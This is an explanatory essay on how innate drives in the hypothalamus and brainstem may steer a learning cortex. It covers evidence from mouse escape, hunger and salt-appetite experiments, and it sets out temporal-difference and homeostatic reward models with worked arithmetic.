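McCaleb hopes that designs based on the brain will be more efficient and "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". But a machine could perceive a kitchen as people do and go there for quite different reasons. The programme's stated problems include how to identify which action earned a reward, but solving that would not determine what to reward.

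### Which theories fit with goals from outside?

Byrnes's division of the brain requires a cortex that can learn about the world and a separate source of reward. Predictive coding fits this without modification, and *Predictive coding and motor control* treats it as a set of ideas to map onto the neocortex's methods for modelling the world. Approximations to backpropagation fit equally well. George's models do too, because learning from scratch allows for innate structure in the learner. These theories compete with one another and with Hawkins's, but whichever is right, the answer to where goals come from would change little.

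Rao's 2024 theory mostly fits too, but it allows each level of the cortex to have its own reward function. In his building example, the program learned each high-level action through a reward for reaching a corner of a room. If a higher cortical area can reward a lower one for reaching a subgoal, then the hypothalamus and brainstem don't supply every training signal for action. They could still supply the final goal, but the cortex would do more of its own steering than in the simplest version of the proposal.

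Active inference can be compatible with the innate-drives view or compete with it, depending on where the protected expectations are. If genes fix expectations about the body, such as its temperature and energy reserves, the hypothalamus could hold them, and the two views would differ mostly in notation. If the expectations belong to the cortex's own model of the world, the views conflict. Genes would then have to set expectations about things the cortex has not yet learned to represent, or the cortex would have to acquire its basic preferences the same way it acquires beliefs. The theories also disagree about whether the brain needs a separate reward signal, so the interpretation of dopamine is important to the dispute.

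## What do the hypothalamus and brainstem supply?

In Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus and brainstem produce some behaviour without the cortex and send signals upward that determine what the cortex and striatum learn to do.

Chen and Macosko illustrate the first job with swallowing. A circuit at the bottom of the brainstem activates dozens of muscles in the head in a precise order. It also adjusts to breathing, so that food doesn't go into the airway, and to the contents of the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to "business logic", programmers' term for code that handles particular rules and exceptions one at a time, as tax software does. Learning would be a poor way to acquire this skill, because an animal has to swallow from birth and a single mistake can kill it.

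For the second job, the lower structures supply reward, but they can also correct particular outputs of the learning subsystem, change how quickly a region learns, or point the eyes at things worth learning about.

### A shadow overhead

The best-studied example of direct action is a mouse's escape from birds of prey. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a computer screen for a ceiling and a shelter in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared on the grey screen. It grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's field of view in a quarter of a second, as the outline of an approaching bird might. It stayed that size for another quarter of a second, and the sequence repeated 15 times. Most of the ten mice ran for the shelter, three of them before the disc had finished growing, and the others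 froze.

The escape response depended on both the disc's appearance and its position. No mouse fled within a second from a white disc that grew or shrank, or from a disc that got darker without changing size. A growing black disc on a screen below the floor had no effect. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice escaped in 42 of 56 trials when the disc was overhead and in 36 of 68 when it was to one side. They typically took 0.45 seconds to react to the overhead disc and 1.79 seconds to react to the side disc.

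The mice in Yilmaz and Meister's experiment responded the first time they saw the disc, which shows that mice don't have to learn about predators. But they were two to three months old and had ordinary visual experience, so the experiment doesn't show that mice could respond without it. Mice from the same strain always fled and never froze when the laboratory was at Harvard, but some froze after it moved to Caltech. Yilmaz and Meister suspect that housing conditions had changed the animals' internal state.

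The escape depends on the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain that receives signals from the retina and helps turn the eyes and head. It connects to the periaqueductal grey, another part of the midbrain, which starts the run. Evans and colleagues (2018) found that this connection is weak and unreliable, which creates a threshold for running because the cells that start the run fire only when the colliculus is strongly active. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced escape and freezing to two separate groups of cells in the colliculus.

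The visual cortex seems to matter little for this reaction. When Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025, *Overwriting an instinct*) silenced several of its higher areas, mice that had never seen the disc were as likely to flee as usual. Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014, *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses*) found that the cortex affects how strongly cells in the colliculus respond to a growing disc, but not which patterns they respond to.

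The amygdala is harder to fit into Byrnes's account. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* describes a route from the colliculus through the thalamus to the amygdala, and reports that damage to the amygdala blocked every defensive response to the disc. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, but if its outputs start out useless to the animal, it is odd that a mouse needs it to flee from something it has never seen. Perhaps the damage disturbed the midbrain circuits indirectly, or perhaps the amygdala contains some useful connections from the start. Mederos and colleagues describe the midbrain pathway as sufficient without the forebrain, which includes the amygdala, so researchers disagree about how much of the brain this instinct requires.

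### Two routes for each sense

Genes can specify both a hawk detector in the colliculus and its connections to the circuit for running. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have used the visual cortex instead. The visual cortex may learn to represent a growing dark shape overhead, but it does so in different cells in each mouse, so genes can't connect those cells to the running circuit. Genes can't attach a reward to a learned concept for the same reason.

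Byrnes therefore expects each sense to have two routes into the brain, one to a region that learns and one to a region that mostly doesn't. Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex and the superior colliculus. Taste signals go to an area of the cortex and to a cluster of cells in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In fruit flies, smell signals reach both the mushroom body, where the fly learns about odours, and a separate region called the lateral horn. Byrnes says he would deliberately build both routes into a machine, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

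His argument works better for complicated things than for simple ones. The visual cortex has a map of the visual field and cells tuned to edges before the animal first sees, so genes could in principle connect the part of the map that covers the sky to an escape circuit. Doing this for hawks as a category would be much harder. At least one defensive reaction seems to use the cortex. According to the review *The Mouse Superior Colliculus*, mice stop moving when a light flashes, and do so less when experimenters silence the output cells of the primary visual cortex.

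### Newborns and faces

Human newborns prefer to look at faces. They also prefer simple patterns with more elements in the top half than the bottom, such as an upside-down triangle of blobs. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months, only the preference for faces remains.

*Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes two mechanisms that the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 to explain such behaviour. Conspec lies below the cortex and, from birth, detects the rough layout of a face. Conlearn is in the cortex and learns to recognise faces because Conspec keeps directing the infant's attention to them. On this theory, the lower structures train the cortex by influencing what it sees, without necessarily rewarding anything. That fits the experiments on monkeys raised without seeing faces, in which the cortex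 needed experience of faces to form its face patches. An inborn tendency to look at faces would ensure that normal infants got this experience.

Newborns might instead have a general preference for top-heavy patterns, which happens to pick out faces. They have also usually seen human faces for several hours before they are tested. To avoid this problem, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face, alongside human newborns, in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. Chicks have an inborn preference for face-like patterns, according to *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress*. The same review describes recordings from human infants that suggest some cortical areas also respond to faces, so Conspec may not be the only mechanism involved early in life.

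The superior colliculus is the leading candidate for Conspec. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 605 cells there. Among the 216 that responded to pictures, responses to three dark blobs on a bright oval were faster than responses to geometric shapes or photographs of faces. From similar recordings, *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the colliculus contains an innate template for faces.

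Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, showed two adult macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and manufactured objects. They matched the five groups for contrast, size and fine detail. Within 60 milliseconds, about half of the 222 cells they recorded in the superior colliculus responded differently to the groups, and nearly all of these responded most strongly to faces. Face-selective areas of the cortex usually take longer, 80 to 100 milliseconds. But when the researchers temporarily shut down the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex, the cells in the colliculus almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. This relay has no known direct connection to the colliculus in primates, so the signals probably reach the colliculus through the primary visual cortex.

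Asterisk describes the colliculus as a separate visual system that can detect faces before the learning subsystem has discovered what they look like. In adult macaques, at least, the two systems are not separate. Yu and colleagues built a simple computer model of edge-detecting cells in the primary visual cortex, and it could also tell the face pictures from the others with about 80 percent accuracy. The colliculus may therefore use edge signals from the cortex, which genes can help to prepare before birth, without any learned idea of a face. Alternatively, newborn monkeys may rely on the direct route from the retina and come to depend on the cortex as they grow up. An experiment on adults can't distinguish between these possibilities.

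### Turning hunger on and off

Researchers have studied hunger by controlling AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active as an animal goes without food. They can make these cells sensitive to light, then switch them on or off through an optical fibre. Activating the cells makes mice search for food and eat intensely. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* recounts that mice stop eating and can starve when the cells are silenced.

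Although these cells drive eating, their activity drops within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and stays low during the meal. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, briefly activated the cells while there was no food in the cage. When food arrived after the stimulation had ended, the mice still ate voraciously. The cells evidently start a process that outlasts their own activity, and researchers have since attributed this to neuropeptide Y, a chemical the cells release.

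AgRP neurons also affect what mice learn. A mouse will eat more in a place where it has previously found food, but only if it was hungry when it learned about the place. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues found that briefly inhibiting these cells, as the sight of food normally does, promotes this kind of learning (*Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, 2023). So the same small group of cells contributes to both jobs of the steering subsystem.

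AgRP neurons seem to be only one of the mechanisms that evolved to make animals eat. Adult mice starve if researchers destroy these cells, but *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that destroying them in newborns has little effect on feeding. Some of the cells' connections don't form until about a week after birth, which may give the young brain time to compensate.

Thirst works in a similar way. Chen and Macosko cite a 2015 experiment in which Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker stimulated cells in the subfornical organ, a small structure near the hypothalamus that monitors the blood. Activating one group of cells made mice that had already drunk their fill start drinking again within seconds. Activating a second group made thirsty mice drink much less. Other researchers have found cells in rodents that produce itching, nausea or the effects of social isolation when stimulated.

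### What people feel

A mouse can't describe its experience, so these experiments don't reveal whether stimulation produces a feeling or only the behaviour that usually goes with one. The psychiatrist Jules Masserman raised this doubt in the 1940s. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, describes how Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats while they drank milk or licked their fur. The cats showed signs of emotion but hardly interrupted what they were doing, and the signs vanished as soon as he turned off the current. Masserman concluded that the reactions were mechanical, like the twitch of a muscle. He also saw emotional behaviour in cats after he had removed the hypothalamus.

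*Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with electrodes in 170 brain regions who could report what stimulation felt like. When the hypothalamus was stimulated, the patient felt no anger but reported profound shame, sadness and fear. In animals, stimulation near the same part of the hypothalamus causes attacks that scientists have called "sham rage". Tests with different current strengths and sham trials without stimulation supported a real effect. Single pulses to the hypothalamus produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several parts of the cortex.

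The patient's report is evidence against Masserman's claim that stimulation produces only mechanical reactions. It doesn't show that shame is located in the hypothalamus, because the pulse may have produced a simpler unpleasant state that the cortex then interpreted as shame. The study also had only one patient. Neudorfer and colleagues analysed 627 responses to stimulation in and around the hypothalamus in 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, and found that stimulating different places produced different effects. We would expect this from a collection of specialised circuits, although many of the responses were bodily rather than emotional.

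### Living without a cortex

If drives come from below the cortex, an animal should still have them when the cortex is gone. Researchers have removed the neocortex from many rats, some soon after birth, and the neuroscientist Björn Merker reviewed this work in 2007. The rats eat, drink, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. They can mate, and females can raise pups, though less competently than usual. They do as well as normal rats on some tests of learning.

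Rats without a cortex have more trouble with skilled or organised behaviour. They use their paws and tongues clumsily. They perform parts of nest-building but don't finish a nest, and they may carry food around without hoarding it. This suggests that the urge to do these things survives, but that rats need the cortex to organise the separate actions into a plan.

Removing the neocortex leaves the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum in place, so these rats have lost only part of Byrnes's learning subsystem. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren came closer to isolating the lower structures by cutting through rats' brains just above the midbrain, which disconnected the hypothalamus as well as everything above it. The rats never looked for food, so the researchers had to feed them by tube. But they swallowed sugar water dripped into their mouths, and swallowed less when they were full. Unlike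 normal rats, they didn't learn to reject a taste after it was followed by illness. The brainstem alone could evaluate a taste and respond to it, but it couldn't change the response after a bad experience.

Children with hydranencephaly are born with almost no cortex, usually because its blood supply was damaged before birth. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and his colleagues described four such children, who could tell familiar people from strangers, enjoyed particular pieces of music and responded with suitable emotions. Other children with the condition smile, laugh and cry. They don't learn to speak, most never walk, and they depend on others for all their care.

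These children plainly have likes and dislikes, so the cortex is probably not the only source of motives. However, many of them have some surviving cortex, and a brain damaged so early may develop unusually. They also recognize familiar people, so some learning took place, either in the surviving cortex or elsewhere in the brain.

### Many kinds of cell

In 2023 several teams published catalogues of the cells in the entire mouse brain, sorted by which genes were active in each cell. One team, led by Zizhen Yao at the Allen Institute, sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters. The teams found the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum contained far more neurons but mostly repeated the same types, with modest local differences. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one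 estimate gave it as many as 1,000 types.

Chen and Macosko, whose preprint takes its two subsystems from Byrnes, argue that his division should lead us to expect this. A learning system can store more if it has more copies of the same parts, much as engineers can enlarge a neural network without changing its code. They point out that the cortex doubled in size in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line, mainly because the cells that produce cortical neurons divided more. A system of innate reactions can't grow this way, because reactions such as swallowing and hunger require different circuits, and copying one circuit doesn't produce the other.

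They express the difference as a power law. If T is the number of cell types in a region and N is its number of neurons, then

T = c × Nᵇ,

where c is a constant and b determines how quickly types increase. They describe the relation as sublinear in the learning subsystem, which means that b is less than 1, and superlinear in the steering subsystem, where it is more than 1. To take invented values, if b is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has about 1.6 times as many types. If b is 1.2, it has about 16 times as many.

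The numbers depend partly on how anatomists divide the brain. Combining two neighbouring areas of cortex that contain the same cell types doubles the neurons but adds no types, whereas combining two neighbouring brainstem regions with no types in common doubles both. Much of the contrast between the two curves may therefore simply reflect that neighbouring regions share cell types in the cortex but not in the brainstem. This difference is still important, but it is not a law about how brains grow.

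Chen and Macosko don't discuss several other explanations. The embryonic brainstem and hypothalamus form from many small zones with different active genes, and adult cells may keep traces of their origin even if they do similar work. Cortical cells with similar gene activity may do different work because they have different connections. The hypothalamus also controls the body through many hormones and other chemical signals, so it needs cells that make them, whether or not any of those cells train the cortex. The thalamus is highly varied too, although much of it works closely with the cortex and Byrnes assigns it to neither side as a whole.

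The experiments on hunger and thirst show that at least some of these cell types have distinct jobs, which helps to rule out the idea that the variety is merely left over from development. But a catalogue of cells doesn't show which ones control swallowing and which send a reward. It is therefore better evidence that genes specify the lower structures in detail than that those structures provide the cortex with its goals. Chen and Macosko are also interpreting data that their own laboratories helped to collect, so independent tests of their argument would be valuable.

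### The triune brain

Dividing the brain into a learner and a set of drives invites comparison with a discredited theory. In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that evolution built the human brain in three layers, first a reptilian brain for instinct, then a limbic system for emotion and finally a neocortex for reason. Carl Sagan made the idea famous, and in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen complained that psychologists still repeat it. Evolution modified existing parts of the brain instead of stacking new ones on an unchanged reptile's brain. Paul Cisek reached a similar conclusion in 2019 when he traced the history of the vertebrate brain. The earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had a pallium, the tissue from which the mammalian neocortex later developed.

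Byrnes accepts all of this, as do Chen and Macosko, because they divide the brain by function and think both parts are ancient. An early fish could have had a simple learning system under the control of a simple hypothalamus, and the fruit fly's mushroom body suggests that the arrangement may be older still. Both parts have changed a great deal since. According to figures that Byrnes has collected, the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22 percent of a frog's brain by volume, 51 percent of a chicken's, 77 percent in some parrots and 87 percent in humans. The midbrain has also continued to evolve new cell types.

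They trace compassion and curiosity to the steering subsystem too, so they don't contrast a noble cortex with crude instincts. Hawkins is more open to this criticism because he divides the brain by evolutionary age.

This reply resolves the objection about evolution, but it doesn't show that the brain divides into a part that learns and a part that doesn't. The lower structures learn more than a simple version of the theory would suggest.

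### Learning not to run

Mice can learn to ignore a shadow overhead if nothing bad follows it. Mederos and colleagues trained mice to do this by blocking the way to their shelter and showing them progressively darker discs overhead. After they removed the barrier, normal mice rarely fled even from the darkest disc, but mice whose higher visual areas of the cortex had been silenced during training kept fleeing. Silencing the same areas after a mouse had learned made no difference, so the memory was stored elsewhere.

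The team found it in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small structure next to the thalamus that can inhibit the superior colliculus. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* (Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that stimulating this nucleus stops mice from escaping and that suppressing it makes them flee more readily. In the new experiment, trained mice fled again as soon as the researchers silenced the nucleus. Untrained mice stopped fleeing when the researchers activated only the cells there that receive signals from the higher visual areas. During learning, these cells became less inhibited, so they responded more strongly to the disc.

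The cortex had in effect trained a lower structure, the reverse of the usual direction in Byrnes's scheme. The hippocampus can also be involved. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* found that mice rely on it both to lose their fear of the disc and to regain it.

Asterisk says the steering subsystem can rewire itself much less than the cortex can, but Byrnes and his supporters don't claim that it is fixed. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the strength of an animal's drives, which they compare to changing the value of a variable in a program without rewriting the code. The mouse's learning mostly fits that comparison, because the mouse kept its disc detector and its escape circuit, and learning changed how strongly one restrained the other.

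The results also don't show that the cortex is a source of goals. The mouse may have stopped running because running takes effort and staying did it no harm, and both considerations could come from innate drives. But an adult animal's reactions are no longer exactly the ones its genes specified, because its cortex has helped revise them.

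## How does an innate drive become a desire for something learned?

Some cells in the hypothalamus respond to blood sugar, but nothing there represents a cake shop, and genes can't attach a reward to a concept that a person hasn't learned yet. A hungry person will still look up a cake shop's opening hours, catch a bus and stand in a queue, even though none of these steps raises their blood sugar.

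If all motives come from innate drives, the brain needs some way to pass the value of sugar back to earlier steps, such as the queue and the bus. The most influential theory of how it does this came from machine learning.

### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning is the method by which a chess program can correct its estimates before the game ends. Its central formula is

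δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now).

V(now) is the learned value of the present situation, V(next) is the value of the one that follows, and r is any reward that arrives between them. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. The learner uses it to correct the earlier estimate:

V(now, corrected) = V(now) + α × δ,

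where the learning rate α is the share of the error that it corrects at once.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets a drop of juice, which gives a reward of 1. At first the tone and the light have a value of 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so we can treat the moment before it as having a value of 0.

| Trial | Error at tone | Error at light | Error at juice | Tone's value afterwards | Light's value afterwards |
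|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and the light gains half the juice's value. On the second, the light is worth 0.5 when it follows a tone worth 0, so the tone gains value before the juice arrives. The errors in each trial always add up to 1, but they come earlier as training goes on. If the experimenter leaves out the juice after many trials, the error at the moment the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

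Value could pass in the same way from the taste of cake to the shop, and from the shop to the bus, but discounting weakens it at each step. If γ were 0.9, an event ten steps before the light would end up with a value of about 0.35.

### Dopamine neurons

Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. Before training, these cells fired in a brief burst when a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that a temporal-difference error should behave this way.

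The theory also predicts that the dopamine signal will move gradually from the reward toward the cue during learning, as in the middle rows of the table. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reported such a shift in mice.

In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the bursts cause learning, which recordings alone can't show. They used rats that had learned that a sound predicted sugar. If experimenters then add a light to the sound, rats normally learn little about the light, because they already expect the sugar and there is no prediction error. When Steinberg's team activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the light.

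Dopamine neurons need information about both the reward and the expectation to compute an error. In 2012, Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida and colleagues traced these neurons' inputs in mice with a virus that travels backward across a single synapse, and found many in the striatum, pallidum, hypothalamus and brainstem. This fits the proposal, since the striatum could supply the learned expectation and the lower structures the innate evaluation. But later recordings from the input cells showed that many already carried a mixture of reward and expectation, so the two roles are not cleanly separated.

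Dopamine neurons send much of their output back to the striatum, where dopamine changes the strength of connections from the cortex. Many neuroscientists compare this loop to actor-critic learning, in which the critic estimates value, the actor chooses what to do, and the same error trains both. Suppose a rat stands at a fork with a value of 0.5. If it turns left and reaches a place with a value of 0.8, the error of +0.3 raises the critic's estimate for the fork and makes the actor more likely to turn left next time, even though the rat hasn't reached any food yet.

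### Forecasting the brainstem's reactions

The body has to prepare differently for different events. Someone about to eat needs saliva, and someone about to meet a lion needs a faster heartbeat. A single estimate of value can't distinguish these needs, so Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains dozens to hundreds of learned predictors, each of which forecasts one reaction of the steering subsystem. One might forecast salivation, another goosebumps and another release of the stress hormone cortisol. The most important predictor, which serves as the critic, forecasts what he calls valence, roughly how good or bad the steering subsystem will rate the present thought or situation.

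Each predictor takes the activity of the cortex as input. Suppose a mouse gets a shock and freezes. Circuits in the brainstem produce the freezing and send a correction to the predictor for freezing, which had failed to forecast it. The predictor adjusts its connections so that whatever was active in the cortex just before the shock will trigger the forecast next time. The brainstem circuit only has to register the shock when it happens, not recognise the warning signs.

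The cortex represents thoughts and plans as well as sights and sounds, so the predictors can respond to thoughts and plans too. For example, Byrnes said in a talk that after someone has burned a finger on a hot stove, merely thinking about touching the stove can be a little unpleasant. In his account, this is how a drive in the hypothalamus or brainstem comes to affect ideas those structures can't represent.

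If the steering subsystem has no better information, it acts on the forecast, so a person begins to salivate before the food arrives. If its own circuits have clear evidence, such as a mouth full of food or a long wait in which none appears, they override the forecast and train the predictor. Byrnes uses this to explain how the psychiatrist David Burns says he lost his fear of heights at school. A teacher had him stand on top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. After about 15 minutes of terror, he suddenly felt calm, and the fear did not return. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem eventually cancelled an alarm that had gone on too long, which trained the predictor to treat the ladder as safe. He admits that this is speculative.

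Pleasant plans work in a similar way. Someone who feels cold downstairs thinks of a sweater and spends thirty seconds fetching it. The brainstem has no evidence of warmth during the walk, so it relies on the forecast of valence, which keeps the person moving. What the person sees changes between the staircase and the drawer, but the idea of putting on the sweater stays active in the cortex the whole time. Learning can therefore connect the pleasure to that idea in one step, instead of passing value back through every stage of the walk. This would make value fade less over long sequences.

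Byrnes also defines value differently from standard reinforcement learning, where it usually means the expected sum of future rewards. He thinks the brain's version is closer to a forecast of the steering subsystem's next clear judgement. For example, a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. The two definitions give the same answer in a chess program whose only reward comes at the end of the game.

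He places the valence predictor in a large part of the striatum, and most of the others in smaller areas that include parts of the amygdala. He says he has no decisive proof for this, but it is consistent with the anatomy he cites, in which small groups of cells in these areas connect to many targets in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### From the first bite to an order at the bakery

Byrnes's main example is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake he had eaten once, two years earlier. By then his cortex had spent decades learning to predict the world and could represent cakes, bakeries and birthdays, but none of that knowledge made him want this particular cake.

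As he raised the first forkful, his predictors forecast a mildly pleasant taste. Signals from his tongue then reached the medulla, in the brainstem, where innate circuits combined the taste with information about his bodily state and produced a stronger reaction than forecast. The steering subsystem sent corrections that changed the predictors, so the idea of eating prinsesstårta now triggered a forecast of high valence. An innate response to sweetness and fat had become attached to a learned concept.

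To get another slice, he had to turn this liking into a plan. In Byrnes's account, the cortex keeps generating thoughts, and the steering subsystem strengthens those with positive valence and discards those with negative valence. An idle thought about the cake is slightly attractive, a possible way to get some is more attractive, a firm decision to get it is even more so, and a forkful on its way to the mouth is the most attractive. The predictors have learned from experience that each kind of thought tends to lead to the next. Valence therefore rises as soon as a person moves from daydreaming to planning, and falls if they drift back.

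A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that vividly imagining the cake should activate the idea of eating it more strongly than looking for a cash machine would, even though the search is more likely to end in cake. If valence depended only on how vivid the idea was, people would fantasise and never go out. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain some signal that distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the predictors learn early in life to use it. In January 2026 he rewrote this part of the theory so that it no longer depends on what the signal is. His reply is plausible, but it relies on an unidentified signal to explain the hardest part of planning.

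*social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. It argues that Byrnes orders the cake because he learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering it, not because he plans with a model of the world. Much everyday behaviour probably works this way. But something still has to trigger a learned routine, and the routine doesn't explain why he wants this cake and not another.

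The other predictors can interfere with a plan. Byrnes imagines someone who feels sick while ordering a cake for next week. Thinking about the order triggers a weak forecast of eating, and because the person is nauseated now, the steering subsystem makes the thought unpleasant. The person may place the order anyway, perhaps because the forecast of valence is strong enough, or because they like to think of themselves as someone who plans ahead.

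### Why reward must depend on the body

Food has to be more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, because a fixed reward for sweetness would keep the animal eating after it had had enough. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) gives similar examples for water, warmth and coolness. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive these changes from a formula for reward.

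They start with a setpoint for each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose. Let h* be the setpoint for one quantity and h its present level. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its setpoints:

D = (sum of |h* − h|ⁿ over all the quantities)^(1/m).

The constants n and m determine how quickly the drive grows as the body gets further from its setpoints. If an outcome changes the body from state H to state H + K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

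r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, so that with only one need the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. A snack adds 3 units of energy. If an animal is 10 units short, the snack lowers its drive from 100 to 49, so the reward is 51. If the animal is only 4 units short, the drive falls from 16 to 1 and the reward is 15. If it is 1 unit short, the snack takes it 2 units past the setpoint, the drive rises from 1 to 4, and the reward is −3.

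Under the same formula, an urgent need reduces the reward for meeting other needs. If the animal that is 4 units short of energy is also 10 units short of water, the snack lowers its drive only from about 101.3 to 100.0, so the reward is about 1.3 instead of 15.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its total reward under this definition also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can over time, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the proof fails because the animal could let its temperature drop dangerously and warm up a week later, and the rewards for warming up would exactly cancel the earlier penalties. With discounting, the animal earns more total reward by warming up sooner.

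An animal that learns from these rewards can also act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue each day, then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. When the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, the animals became warmer than normal, which suggests they had learned to compensate in advance. A simulated learner with Keramati and Gutkin's reward did the same.

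Digestion is slow, so the brain can't wait for food to reach the blood before it calculates a reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it uses taste and smell to estimate the food's benefit. Saccharin would then be rewarding because its taste leads the brain to overestimate its energy. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, although both reduced later drinking. But taste can't be the only source of information. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice unable to taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water, evidently because of its effects after they swallowed it.

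The theory works best for needs with a measurable setpoint. It is less clear what the setpoint would be for curiosity, or for the human wish for status that Byrnes includes among the innate drives.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Even if the reward depends on the body's needs, a learner that stores one value for each cue will be slow to respond when those needs change. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. Very salty water disgusts a healthy rat but attracts one that is short of sodium.

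The researchers trained rats in a box where a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted salt water, three times as concentrated as seawater, straight into the rat's mouth. A different lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and another was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

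Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition the animals had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them chew any metal.

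A stored value can't change so quickly. Suppose the lever had a value of −1, salt water was now worth +1, and the learning rate was 0.2. The value would rise to −0.6 after one taste, then to −0.28, −0.02 and 0.18 after the next three. A rat would need four tastes before the lever became slightly attractive, but these rats had none. When their sodium returned to normal, the lever lost most of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the concentrated salt water since the day of the depletion test.

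The result fits earlier work. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes experiments in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt because experimenters had mixed the two. When the rats later needed sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter liquid even without salt in it.

These rats must have combined what they had learned about the cue with their current condition. In Keramati and Gutkin's framework, a learner could do this by predicting the taste that follows the lever and calculating how much that taste would reduce its current drive. Byrnes gives a similar explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), in which a learned predictor forecasts a salty taste whatever the rat's condition. An innate rule in the steering subsystem then gives that forecast negative valence in a healthy rat and positive valence in one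 that lacks sodium.

Recordings suggest that bodily state also changes the dopamine signal. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), dopamine neurons in normal rats were less active than usual when the animals tasted salt. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks in activity than the researchers had seen with sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) reports that a reinforcement learning model could reproduce this interaction between taste and need once its reward depended on a drive.

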